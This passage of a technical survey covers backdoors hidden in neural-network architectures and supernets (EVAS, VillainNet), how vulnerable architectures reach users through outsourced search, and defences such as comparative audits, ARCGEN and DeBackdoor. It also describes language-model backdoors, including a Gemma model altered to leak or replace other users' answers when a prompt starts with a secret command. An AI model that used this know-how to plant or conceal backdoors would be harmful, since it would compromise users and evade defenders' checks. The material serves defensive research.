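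### Testing only the subnetworks in use

A company that will use only ten subnetworks can test those ten instead of sampling at random, since a backdoor in any other subnetwork would never run. Behnam and colleagues assume that a system serves requests using a small, roughly constant number of subnetworks. Searching through $10^{19}$ subnetworks is a problem for someone who wants to certify the whole supernet, such as a model-sharing platform.

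A backdoor in a rarely used subnetwork is hard to find but almost never active. Putting it in a common subnetwork makes it active often but easier to find. Oygenblik and colleagues recognise the problem of inactivity and offer the computation distance as a way to reach a range of similar subnetworks. In their tests, however, this distance left an average of 59 detectable subnetworks in 1,000, compared with 25 for the distance based on edits and 15 for the one based on shared parameters.

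The supernets in the tests may also have far fewer than $10^{19}$ subnetworks. They follow a later design that gives all blocks in a stage the same width. Three widths and three depths in each of five stages give $9^5 = 59{,}049$ combinations, not counting differences in filter size. Neural Cleanse could not check that many in a reasonable time, but a detector that took 13 milliseconds per subnetwork would need about 13 minutes.

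### Fast detectors and the shared last layer

Such fast detectors exist for ordinary networks. DFBScanner, by Yu, Fang and colleagues, looks for unusual weights in a network's last layer and takes about one millisecond. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HTell, which feeds random numbers into the last part of the network and checks whether one class comes up too often. HTell takes about 13 milliseconds, finds 99.0% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2.1% of clean ones.

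Neither detector has been tried on a supernet, and their speed may not help there. *SOLAR* points out that subnetworks of different widths typically share one output layer. The adjustable parts of an OFA supernet are inside its stages, so its subnetworks probably share their last layer too. DFBScanner would then give the same result for every subnetwork, and HTell nearly the same. One scan might expose the backdoor without any sampling, or every scan might miss it, depending on whether a backdoor confined to one subnetwork detectably changes the shared layer. Nobody seems to have tested this.

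Both detectors also need calibration on many clean and backdoored models of the same architecture. HTell's calibration used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models across its test architectures. Repeating this with supernets that each take 1,000 GPU hours to train would be impractical, though a defender could fine-tune copies of one supernet instead.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know the supernet's architecture and the rules by which the device selects subnetworks. In the paper's example, a self-driving car slows down in a storm and switches to a larger, more accurate subnetwork. An attacker who knows this rule can target that subnetwork, which effectively makes bad weather part of the trigger. Oygenblik and colleagues concede that linking a real situation to a particular subnetwork is difficult without detailed knowledge of the system, but they assume that a skilled attacker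 could reverse-engineer it.

The attacker also needs control over training. Someone who can only add poisoned images cannot change the training objective, so their backdoor would spread to nearly every subnetwork. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish a poisoned supernet, work inside the company that trains it, or infect the training servers with malware. They also mention federated learning as a possible route but know of no documented case. The attack needs only modest computing power, since their whole evaluation took about 100 hours on university equipment.

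They propose no defence. They argue that existing detectors are inadequate because a defender cannot check every subnetwork, and they call for methods designed for supernets. They tested the attack only on OFA supernets, but expect it to work on any supernet that is trained by gradient descent and has a measurable distance between subnetworks.

In January 2026, Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* made much broader claims. It describes a scenario in which hackers take a robotaxi's passengers hostage, and it calls the backdoor nearly undetectable with current tools. The experiments tested only the classification of small images and involved no vehicle or driving software.

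### Related attacks and newer supernets

No follow-up published in 2026 seems to attack or defend a supernet in this way. The closest work concerns backdoors that appear when a user converts a model. In an early example, *Mind Your Heart* (2022), the backdoor stays inactive until the user adds early exits, which let a network stop before its last layer. A scan of the published model misses the backdoor because the trigger affects only the values in an early layer.

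*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes a similar attack on language models. Some weights produce harmful behaviour and others compensate for it. When the user prunes the model, removing less important weights to save memory, the compensation disappears and the harmful behaviour begins. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), a backdoor has almost no effect when the weights are 32-bit, but its success rate rises sharply once the user reduces them to 8 bits.

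In these attacks, as in VillainNet, testing one version of a model reveals little about another version made from the same weights. But these attacks are easier to defend against than VillainNet, because a user normally makes one converted model and can test it before use.

Weight sharing also appears in published language models. *Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (2026) provides a model that contains several smaller ones of different widths. One run of the largest model also produces the outputs of all the smaller ones, so a tester with a suspicious input can check every sub-model at once instead of testing only a sample.

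## Who is exposed when architecture design is outsourced

A user's risk depends on what the supplier controls and what an attacker can do once the model is in use. The table compares five arrangements.

| What the user takes from a supplier | Closest demonstrated attack | What an attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| An architecture, which the user trains | EVAS | A trigger generator and a way to change images before the model receives them |
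| A search space or library of parts | Useless operations in ENAS, which only lower accuracy | A part with a working detector and a search that selects it |
| A cloud AutoML service | None on a real service | Control over the service |
| A pretrained supernet | VillainNet | An image with the coloured square and a device running the target subnetwork |
| Architecture code from a language model | None | Influence over the code and a way to activate what it hides |

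### Published architectures

The EVAS attack assumes a victim who takes only an architecture and trains it on their own data. The attack still succeeded 64.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 after such training, but Pang and colleagues had trained the attack's generator on the victim's own dataset. An attacker could get a public dataset much more easily than a hospital's private scans.

The attacker also needs each image before the model receives it, because the generator computes the trigger from the image. On a website that checks uploaded photos, the attacker can easily run a photo through the generator and upload the result. Attacking a camera in someone else's car is much harder, because the attacker would have to change the image on its way from the camera to the model. Pang and colleagues applied their triggers directly to the pixels of small images. It is unknown whether the triggers would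 survive the resizing and compression that photos usually go through.

A user who copies architecture code without reading it is also exposed to hand-built detectors. If the detector responds to a fixed pattern, the attacker does not need to see the image first.

### Is searching too expensive for users?

Pang and colleagues expect people to adopt other people's architectures because of the "prohibitive computational cost" of searching. The prices in Google Cloud's *About Vertex AI Neural Architecture Search* partly support this. Google estimates that a typical custom search costs $12,680: about $7,400 to try 2,000 candidates, $2,880 to design the shortened training runs that the search uses, and $2,400 to fully train the ten best candidates. Repeating the published search for MnasNet, an image network for phones, costs about $23,000, and the search stage alone takes 25 days on 20 GPUs.

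Google recommends the service only to companies that can spend several thousand dollars on an experiment and have their own model-tuning team, and it advises them to try conventional methods first. By the same estimates, training one published architecture would cost about $240, so adopting one is far cheaper than running such a search.

Users have other cheap options, however. They could train ten randomly chosen architectures for about $2,400 and keep the best, since random choices were nearly as accurate as DARTS in the tests by Coalson and colleagues. They could also run a search themselves. The original four-day DARTS search would cost around $120 at the rate of about $1.23 per GPU hour implied by Google's figures, and the half-hour training-free search by Chen and colleagues would cost less than a dollar. These conversions are rough because the searches ran on different GPUs.

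EVAS searches without training any candidates, and a user could do the same, which weakens the cost argument. However, the scores available for ranking untrained candidates are unreliable. In the search space that Pang and colleagues used, a user can skip the search and look up the best cell in the published results.

The argument is stronger when a network must also meet limits on speed or memory, because a randomly chosen architecture may exceed them. It is strongest for large models that cost a lot to train, but people who adopt those models usually take the trained weights as well.

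### Search spaces and libraries

A supplier who wanted to plant a backdoor through a search space, not just ruin the result, would need a part that behaves normally until the trigger appears. Ma and colleagues describe such a scenario, in which users run a search to assemble a custom model from parts of many existing ones, and some of these parts contain backdoors. They argue that users may be unable to examine each source model closely because there are so many.

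Their experiments used a ResNet-18 modified by hand, with no search, so they do not test this scenario. If a search copied their detector without its direct connection to the input image, the detector would no longer work. A test with a real search would be needed to show that the search selects the backdoored part and that the part still works in its new position.

The scenario also differs from the searches described so far, most of which combine basic operations such as convolutions and pooling. An attacker would have more opportunity in a library of large, ready-made blocks, because users are less likely to read all of the code.

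### Cloud AutoML services

Much of what cloud companies sell as AutoML involves no search over cells or layers. Microsoft's *Set up AutoML to train computer vision models* lists twelve built-in models for image classification, all versions of well-known hand-designed networks such as ResNet, MobileNetV2 and the vision transformer. Users can also bring in models from outside libraries. They can name a network or let the service try several, and Microsoft considers 10 to 20 trials enough for many datasets. Retkowsky (2026) presented the service as a current product in April.

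Someone who controlled this service could steer users towards the most vulnerable network on the list, but would have little to choose from. Microsoft's twelve options do not include VGG, the family most vulnerable to input-aware triggers in the tests by Tao and colleagues.

Google uses the term "architecture search" more broadly for data in tables. In Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for End-to-End AutoML*, an architecture is a set of settings that includes the type of model, which can be a neural network or boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs are added together). The service trains every candidate, selects about ten of the best and combines them into one final model. A weakness in one of the ten would therefore have less influence on the final prediction than if that model were used alone. The experiments on searched architectures and backdoors all used images, so they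 provide little evidence about models for tables.

Google's customers can inspect the architectures that this pipeline evaluated. This partly fills the gap in candidate logs that Childress and colleagues criticise, but customers would still have to trust the service, because it supplies the information. Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflows on Agent Platform* still described the pipeline in August 2026.

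Google's separate architecture search service comes closest to the searches in the research. It can handle spaces of up to $10^{20}$ architectures, and customers can define their own space and their own measure of success. The work is divided in a way that limits what a dishonest operator could do:

1. Google's controller proposes an architecture.
2. The customer's own program trains it briefly, measures the result and reports a score.
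3. The controller uses the scores to propose further candidates.
4. The customer fully trains the ten best.

An operator of a search service could propose only architectures that are easy to attack, but could not easily fake their accuracy, because the customer's program measures it. Nobody seems to have demonstrated such an attack. An insider with this much access could probably do more damage by tampering with the trained models, which also run on the service's computers.

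The accidental risk may matter more. The service evaluates candidates after an hour or two of training, and Pang and colleagues attribute the weakness of searched networks to evaluating candidates early. But unlike DARTS, the service trains each candidate separately, without a supernet. No published test shows whether its architectures are easier to backdoor than hand-designed ones.

Amazon also automates the choice of model. According to AWS's *SageMaker Autopilot*, AWS began moving the interface of its AutoML product in November 2023 to SageMaker Canvas, which covers algorithm selection, training and tuning. In June 2026, Amazon announced that it would stop adding features to nine other SageMaker tools and close them to new customers, but Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) reports that Canvas was not affected.

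Some customers no longer get an architecture chosen for their data. Google Cloud closed its AutoML service for text in June 2025 and the one for video a month later, and it now directs those customers to prompt or fine-tune its Gemini models. Google has already fixed the architecture and trained the weights of these models, so customers cannot retrain them from scratch. In July 2026, Google's list of discontinued features did not include its architecture search service.

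### Models that come with trained weights

A supplier who delivers weights along with an architecture has much more control than the EVAS attacker. If the supplier has used VillainNet to backdoor a supernet, retraining it from scratch to remove the backdoor would mean repeating the compute-intensive training that made the supernet attractive.

Companies have also used automated search to help design several published language models. NVIDIA made the two larger Llama-Nemotron models (2025) by searching for faster versions of Meta's Llama models, in which some layers are replaced with ones that need less computation. For Jet-Nemotron (2025), NVIDIA started from a trained language model, kept part of its weights fixed and searched for a better design of the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. Liquid AI chose the structure of its LFM2 models (2025) with a search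 that accounted for speed and memory use on small devices.

These companies published trained weights, and few users could afford to train such models from scratch. An attacker in the supplier's position could put a backdoor in the weights without needing a backdoor-prone architecture. There is no evidence that any of these searches produced such an architecture, but no published study has tested for it. The EVAS results come from small image networks, so they can't be used to settle the question.

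Someone who edits a language model's architecture directly can backdoor it. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* by adding a few operations to the model file of Gemma-2b-IT, a small Google language model. Servers often process requests from several users together in one batch. When an attacker's prompt begins with a secret command, the altered model copies data between the requests in the batch, so the attacker can receive another user's answer or replace it with one of their own choosing. A third version adds a chosen direction to the model's internal values, which can make the model repeat the victim's question before answering it.

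This attacker only needs to send an ordinary request that the server processes in the same batch as a victim's, and does not have to alter anyone else's input. That makes the attack easier to carry out than EVAS or VillainNet.

The detector adds up some of the values that the first layer computes from the start of the prompt and compares the sum with a stored number. Küchler and colleagues obtained that number by running the command through the model with its existing weights. Retraining from scratch would change the sum, so this detector would probably stop working, unlike the weight-free detectors for images. This difference hardly matters to someone who downloads a finished language model, because they have no need to retrain it from scratch.

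### Architectures written by language models

In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, a language model writes the architecture code. This kind of search avoids the limits that Bober-Irizar and colleagues blamed for the failure of their DARTS search, because a language model can write an exponential, a multiplication or a direct connection from the image to a late layer as easily as a convolution.

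Code of this kind could therefore contain a working detector. That does not mean a language model would write one unasked, or that an attacker could get it to write one in someone else's search. No published study seems to have examined the security of architecture search by language models.

The closest work changes a network's weights and leaves its architecture unchanged. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), researchers gave a general-purpose language model the weights of another network and a plain-language description of the behaviour they wanted. The language model edited the weights directly and returned them for testing. It planted targeted backdoors in networks with different architectures, and these networks kept most of their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

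Childress and colleagues also cite a study in which language models helped design hidden malicious circuits for computer chips. In both studies, someone asked for the malicious result. They show that language models can help an attacker who already controls the design, but they don't cover a user who runs their own search with an honest request.

The user of such a search might face a more ordinary problem, because a language model can propose the same kinds of shallow cells and skip connections that earlier searches favoured, and the conventional search that follows may still judge candidates early in training. Researchers do not yet know whether the resulting architectures are easier to backdoor, but they could find out with the tests they have already used on other searched networks.

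### Official guidance

Government guidance mostly covers architectures under broader categories. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker capabilities it lists include control over training data, model parameters and source code, but it doesn't list control over the architecture separately. A malicious architecture fits best under source code, since architectures usually reach users as code or configuration files.

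In 2023, British and American cyber security agencies and partners in other countries published guidelines for secure AI development. The guidelines advise developers to consider possible attacks when choosing an architecture, training data and training settings, and to get models, data and software libraries from verified suppliers. Using verified suppliers would help against a supplier who hides a detector in code. It would help less against an architecture like the EVAS cell, which contains only standard operations and which a reputable supplier might pass on without knowing of its weakness.

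Childress and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute want supply-chain checks to cover the output of AutoML as well as that of compilers.

### Known incidents

No publicly known attack has used a search to steer victims towards a vulnerable architecture. Childress and colleagues list several "real-world incidents" to show that architectural backdoors are a practical concern, but none involves a search. In December 2022, attackers hijacked a software package used by test versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In February 2024, models containing malware turned up on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Both were ordinary software attacks. The third example is a round of the US government's TrojAI programme, for which researchers made backdoored models to test detectors.

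The survey also cites Protect AI's scanner, which examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. A later passage makes clear that this total covers findings in general, although the survey's introduction gives the impression that all of them concern architectural backdoors. The later passage gives no separate number for architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues attribute the suspicious branches the scanner did flag to changes made after training, when someone converted the model to another file format.

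Küchler and colleagues found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that leak information between users in the same batch. Apparently nobody had planted this architectural fault. It comes from dynamic quantization, which saves computation by storing numbers less precisely and sets the rounding scale based on the current inputs. If all requests in a batch share one scale, an unusual value in one request changes the rounding in the others. This shows that a harmful structure can spread through published models by accident, though this one came from a compression method and not from a search.

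An attack like EVAS would be hard to recognise because an investigator would see an architecture made of standard operations and some misclassifications that an ordinary adversarial attack could also have caused. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. But attackers have less reason to use this method while they can publish models with backdoored weights, since many people download and use such models without retraining them.

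## Checking and hardening a searched architecture

Developers can change a search so that it is less likely to pick easily attacked networks. Pang and colleagues tried this on DARTS and reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack from 99.9% to 84.2%. People who receive an architecture can test it before they use it. They would probably learn the most by attacking it and several random architectures in the same way and comparing the results, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

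### Deeper cells without skip connections

In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang and colleagues tested two changes that follow from their explanation of why searched networks are vulnerable. They made the DARTS cell deeper and replaced its skip connections with 3-by-3 convolutions. The table gives the results of TrojanNN and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. The easy PGD target is the second most likely class, and the hard one is the least likely.

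| Cell | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy lost to the backdoor | PGD, easy target | PGD, hard target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 100.0% | 86.7% |
| Deeper | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| No skip connections | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| Both changes | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 82.0% | 65.6% |

Replacing the skip connections lowered the backdoor's success rate by 1.1 percentage points in the original cell and 6.2 in the deeper one. The figures include no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. An attack that works 84.2% of the time is still a serious threat, and Pang and colleagues conclude that these changes may only partially solve the problem.

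The changes also have drawbacks. The backdoor reduced clean accuracy by 4.6 points in the deeper cells, compared with 2.7 in the original. The larger drop hurts anyone who uses the backdoored model, but it is also easier to notice. Ordinary data poisoning, in which some training labels are wrong, did more damage to the altered cells, especially the deeper ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that a deeper cell has more trouble fitting both the correct and the poisoned examples. A developer with unreliable training data might therefore be worse off with a deeper cell.

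The search can also use the same ideas. DARTS could take five training steps instead of one before evaluating each set of architecture scores, which should weaken its bias toward architectures that learn quickly but makes the search slower. It could also multiply the share of each skip connection by a factor below 1. If a skip connection has a share of 40% and a convolution has 30%, a factor of 0.5 cuts the skip connection to 20%, and DARTS keeps the convolution. The cells in the table appear to be edited versions of the original DARTS cell, so they do not show how well a modified search would work.

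These measures address accidental vulnerability. They would not have excluded the cell that EVAS found, because its depth and number of skip connections both look safe. Its longest path runs through all four nodes, the greatest depth possible in the NATS-Bench space, and it has one skip connection, compared with an average of 1.2 for random cells.

### Searching for robust architectures

Adversarial training is another option once the search has finished. It repeatedly creates adversarial examples against the network during training and teaches it to classify them correctly. When Pang and colleagues applied it on CIFAR-10, the DARTS network was about as accurate and robust as hand-designed ones, but the DrNAS network was less accurate and less robust. Adversarial training might also help against EVAS, whose triggers resemble adversarial examples, but there seems to be no published test of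 this.

Other researchers make robustness part of the search. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, introduce ARNAS, which looks for architectures that respond well to adversarial training. Its search adjusts the architecture in directions that lower the loss on both ordinary and attacked images. If $d$ is a small change to the architecture scores, this means

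$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{clean}} \cdot d < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \nabla_\alpha L_{\text{attacked}} \cdot d < 0.$$

Ou and colleagues also designed the search space so that different kinds of cell can be placed where they most affect accuracy or robustness. They report the strongest robustness among the networks they compared, with competitive accuracy.

The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) notes that all the robust search methods it covers were evaluated on adversarial examples, so robustness in this sense does not include resistance to backdoors. No published search seems to include backdoor resistance as an objective. Backdoor researchers have instead added protective parts to existing networks, such as a "honeypot" that confines the backdoor to the early layers, where a network learns it quickly.

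A developer could reverse the EVAS score so that the search avoids architectures on which a trigger generator should learn quickly. The 25 cells that Pang and colleagues measured suggest that this need not reduce accuracy. The four cells with the lowest scores averaged a 61% attack success rate and 92.6% clean accuracy, while the four with the highest scores averaged 38% and 92.4%. The protection would depend on the score, which ranks similar cells poorly and may not work in other search spaces.

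### Changing one operation

A recipient could also change the supplied cell slightly before training it. In the most vulnerable variant of the EVAS cell, changing the size of any one convolution lowered the attack success rate to about ResNet-18's level or below. The generators in those tests were trained against the altered cells, so an attacker who did not know about the change would probably do worse.

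This defence would take little effort, though it could reduce accuracy slightly. An attacker who expected such changes could look for a cell whose close variants are vulnerable too. The evidence comes from single runs on variants of one cell, so it does not show how often a small change would help.

### Inspecting the architecture

An inspector can look for the traces that a hand-built backdoor leaves. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* recommends rejecting architectures with a direct connection from the input to the output and looking for unusual components. Interval bound propagation is one automated way to find these. It starts with a range of possible inputs and calculates the range of outputs layer by layer.

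The hand-built detector described earlier has the same output range whatever the network's weights are, while a convolution's range depends on its weights. An inspector could therefore repeat the calculation with several sets of random weights and look for components whose range stays the same. This would also flag some harmless components, such as a sigmoid function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1.

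Visual inspection is less reliable. Childress and colleagues cite a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted part. Bober-Irizar and colleagues warn that backdoors are much harder to see in searched networks, which already look irregular and complex.

Childress and colleagues recommend keeping a specification of the intended architecture and comparing the exported model with it. This can expose a branch added by a compiler or file converter, but not an EVAS attack, because the vulnerable cell is the intended architecture. Every operation in that cell comes from the public list, so a check for unknown operations or unexpected paths wouldn't flag it.

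Formal verification has a similar limit. An auditor can try to prove that no small change to an image will activate a suspicious branch, but the EVAS cell has no such branch.

Inspection can still narrow the problem. Six choices fully describe a NATS-Bench cell, so a recipient can read them and rebuild the network with trusted code. Rebuilding it removes any detector hidden in the supplier's code. The remaining question is how vulnerable the ordinary operations are in that arrangement.

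### Rerunning the search or copying the attacker's score

A recipient could ask for the supplier's search code, settings and random seed, and check that the search returns the published architecture. Without the exact seed, a different result is weak evidence of tampering, because an honest search can also return different architectures on different runs. A matching result does not rule out an attack either, because an attacker could run an honest search with many seeds and publish the most vulnerable result. A recipient who has the compute to repeat the search might do better to use their own result.

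Comparing the architecture with its neighbours could reveal an unusual peak in vulnerability. The EVAS cell had the lowest score among the 25 cells Pang and colleagues examined around it. They interpret this as evidence that small changes can lead a search from random cells to vulnerable ones. For a recipient, the same pattern could be a weak warning. A NATS-Bench cell has 24 neighbours that differ in one operation, so one cell in 25 would have the lowest score in its group by chance alone.

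A recipient could instead score every distinct cell in the space with the attacker's measure, which would take little more computation than the EVAS search. A cell from EVAS should rank close to the bottom, because the attack picks the lowest score it finds. If the recipient rejected the lowest 1%, they would also reject about 1% of honestly chosen cells, assuming that honest suppliers' choices are unrelated to the score. The weak correlation between the score and clean accuracy roughly supports that assumption.

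The check would work best against an attacker who used exactly this method. An attacker who expected the check could search with a different measure, or publish a vulnerable cell with a less extreme score. The recipient would also have to guess the design of the attacker's generator, because that design affects the score. In a space as large as that of DARTS, the recipient could only compare the supplied architecture with a random sample.

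### A comparative audit

Measuring vulnerability directly avoids relying on a score. The procedure proposed below is based on the EVAS tests, and no published study seems to have tried it.

1. Rebuild the supplied architecture with trusted code. Draw 19 random architectures from the same search space, leaving out any that are too inaccurate to use.
2. Train three copies of each architecture on the same clean data with the same settings, starting each copy from different random weights.
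3. Train a trigger generator against the first copy of each architecture. Keep the generator's design, the target class, the amount of training and the limit on the trigger's size the same throughout.
4. Apply each generator to test images from outside the target class and measure its success rate on the other two copies.
5. Compare the average success rates of the 20 architectures.

With $k$ copies, the result for an architecture $\alpha$ is

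$$V(\alpha) = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j=2}^{k} \text{ASR}(g_1, f_j),$$

where $g_1$ is the generator trained against the first copy and $f_j$ is copy number $j$.

Testing on other copies matters because a high success rate on the first may come from its particular weights. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Pang and colleagues, ResNet-18 was more vulnerable than Random II before retraining but less vulnerable afterwards. A recipient who tested only the first copy would have misjudged which architecture was more vulnerable to an attacker who supplies no weights.

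The number of random architectures determines how often the audit raises a false alarm. If the supplied architecture is no different from the $n$ random ones, the probability that it comes out as the most vulnerable is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The false alarm rate is 5% with 19 random architectures and 33% with only two, as in the EVAS paper. The real rate could be somewhat lower, because an honest supplier normally chooses an accurate architecture, and accurate architectures tended to be less vulnerable in the test of 900.

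Results for the same cell may differ by about six points between runs, so a recipient who finds a gap of that size should train more copies and more generators before rejecting the architecture. They should also try several target classes, because an attacker can choose the class that works best.

The audit requires 60 trained classifiers and 20 generators. The classifiers alone would cost about $14,400 by the Google estimates quoted earlier, which is more than a typical custom search. The cost would be much lower for small networks like those in NATS-Bench. For larger ones, it would make more sense for one organisation to audit a popular architecture and publish the result than for every user to repeat the work.

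The result is also only relative, so an architecture that passes may still be easy to attack, as ResNet-18 was. A real attacker may have a better generator than the audit's. The audit could also miss a hand-built detector, because some of these block the gradient and would give no signal to a generator that learns by gradient descent. The procedure therefore begins by rebuilding the architecture with trusted code.

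### ARCGEN: a detector for unfamiliar architectures

To build some backdoor detectors, developers train many clean and backdoored models, feed them all the same inputs and teach a classifier to recognise the backdoored ones from their outputs. In *ARCGEN*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that such detectors do poorly on architectures missing from their training examples, because different architectures give different outputs even without a backdoor.

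ARCGEN adds layers that process the outputs before the detector sees them. During training, a second classifier tries to guess each model's architecture from the processed outputs, while the added layers learn to make this impossible. They minimise

$$L_{\text{detect}} - \lambda L_{\text{arch}},$$

where $L_{\text{detect}}$ is the detector's error, $L_{\text{arch}}$ is the error of the classifier that guesses the architecture and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Another part of the training brings together the results for models that have the same backdoor but different architectures.

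The table compares ARCGEN with an earlier detector, MNTD, on GTSRB models poisoned with BadNets. Each number is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Architecture | Used to train the detector | MNTD | ARCGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | Yes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
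| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.62 |

EfficientNetB0, the weakest case, is the only network in the table that came from an architecture search. Yang and colleagues call this low result isolated because ARCGEN did better on EfficientNetB0 with other datasets. The training examples seem to matter more than whether a network came from a search. When they included MobileNetV2, which uses similar building blocks, the result for EfficientNetB0 rose to between 0.73 and 0.90. A detector for NATS-Bench cells might therefore need other NATS-Bench cells among its training examples.

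To build one such detector, the defender has to train 1,536 models, which took about 48 hours on eight GPUs. The same detector can then check many models, but the defender must retrain it for a task with a different number of classes.

ARCGEN has not been tested on anything like EVAS. Its evaluation covered 16,896 models, and all the backdoors in it came from poisoned training. A model with the EVAS cell trains on clean data and never learns a trigger, so it may look clean to a detector trained to recognise poisoned models. ARCGEN also tries to remove the architecture's influence from its features, but in an EVAS attack the weakness is in the architecture.

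### DeBackdoor: searching for a trigger with little data

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) needs no example models. It searches for a trigger that works on the model under test, using only the model's outputs and a few clean images. In the paper's experiments, 32 images were enough.

The user first chooses a template, such as a patch, a pattern blended into the whole image or a warping effect. The program starts with a random trigger of that kind, makes a small change and normally keeps it if the trigger works better. Early on it also accepts some changes that make the trigger worse, so that it doesn't get stuck with a mediocre one. It repeats this up to 10,000 times for each class, which took about a minute or less on one GPU.

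A small improvement in a trigger often changes no predictions, so the ordinary attack success rate gives the search little guidance. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version,

$$\frac{1}{b} \sum_{x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda \delta(x)}},$$

where $b$ is the number of images and $\delta(x)$ is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. If $\lambda$ is 10 and $\delta$ rises from −0.4 to −0.1 for an image, that image's contribution rises from 0.02 to 0.27, although the prediction has not changed.

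DeBackdoor separated clean from backdoored models without error for all blended triggers and most patches. The main exception was a set of MNIST models with patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels, which are large enough to redraw a digit. DeBackdoor also made no errors on LIRA, an attack that, like EVAS, uses a network to compute a different trigger for each image. Popovic and colleagues explain that models poisoned by LIRA also learn a fixed trigger as a by-product, and that their search finds that fixed trigger.

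A cleanly trained EVAS model has no such by-product, though it may have natural weaknesses that a template happens to fit. DeBackdoor could in principle report these, because Popovic and colleagues count any trigger with a high success rate as a vulnerability, whether or not someone planted it. But their standard threshold is a 95% success rate, and the EVAS attack fell well short of that on cleanly trained models. A lower threshold would have to be set by comparing the model with similar clean ones, as in the audit.

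The DeBackdoor tests used only hand-designed networks, and every backdoor in them was planted. Childress and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the method could help uncover architectural backdoors. They also note that current benchmarks rarely include backdoors created through AutoML, so developers of detectors have no standard set of models with such backdoors to test on.
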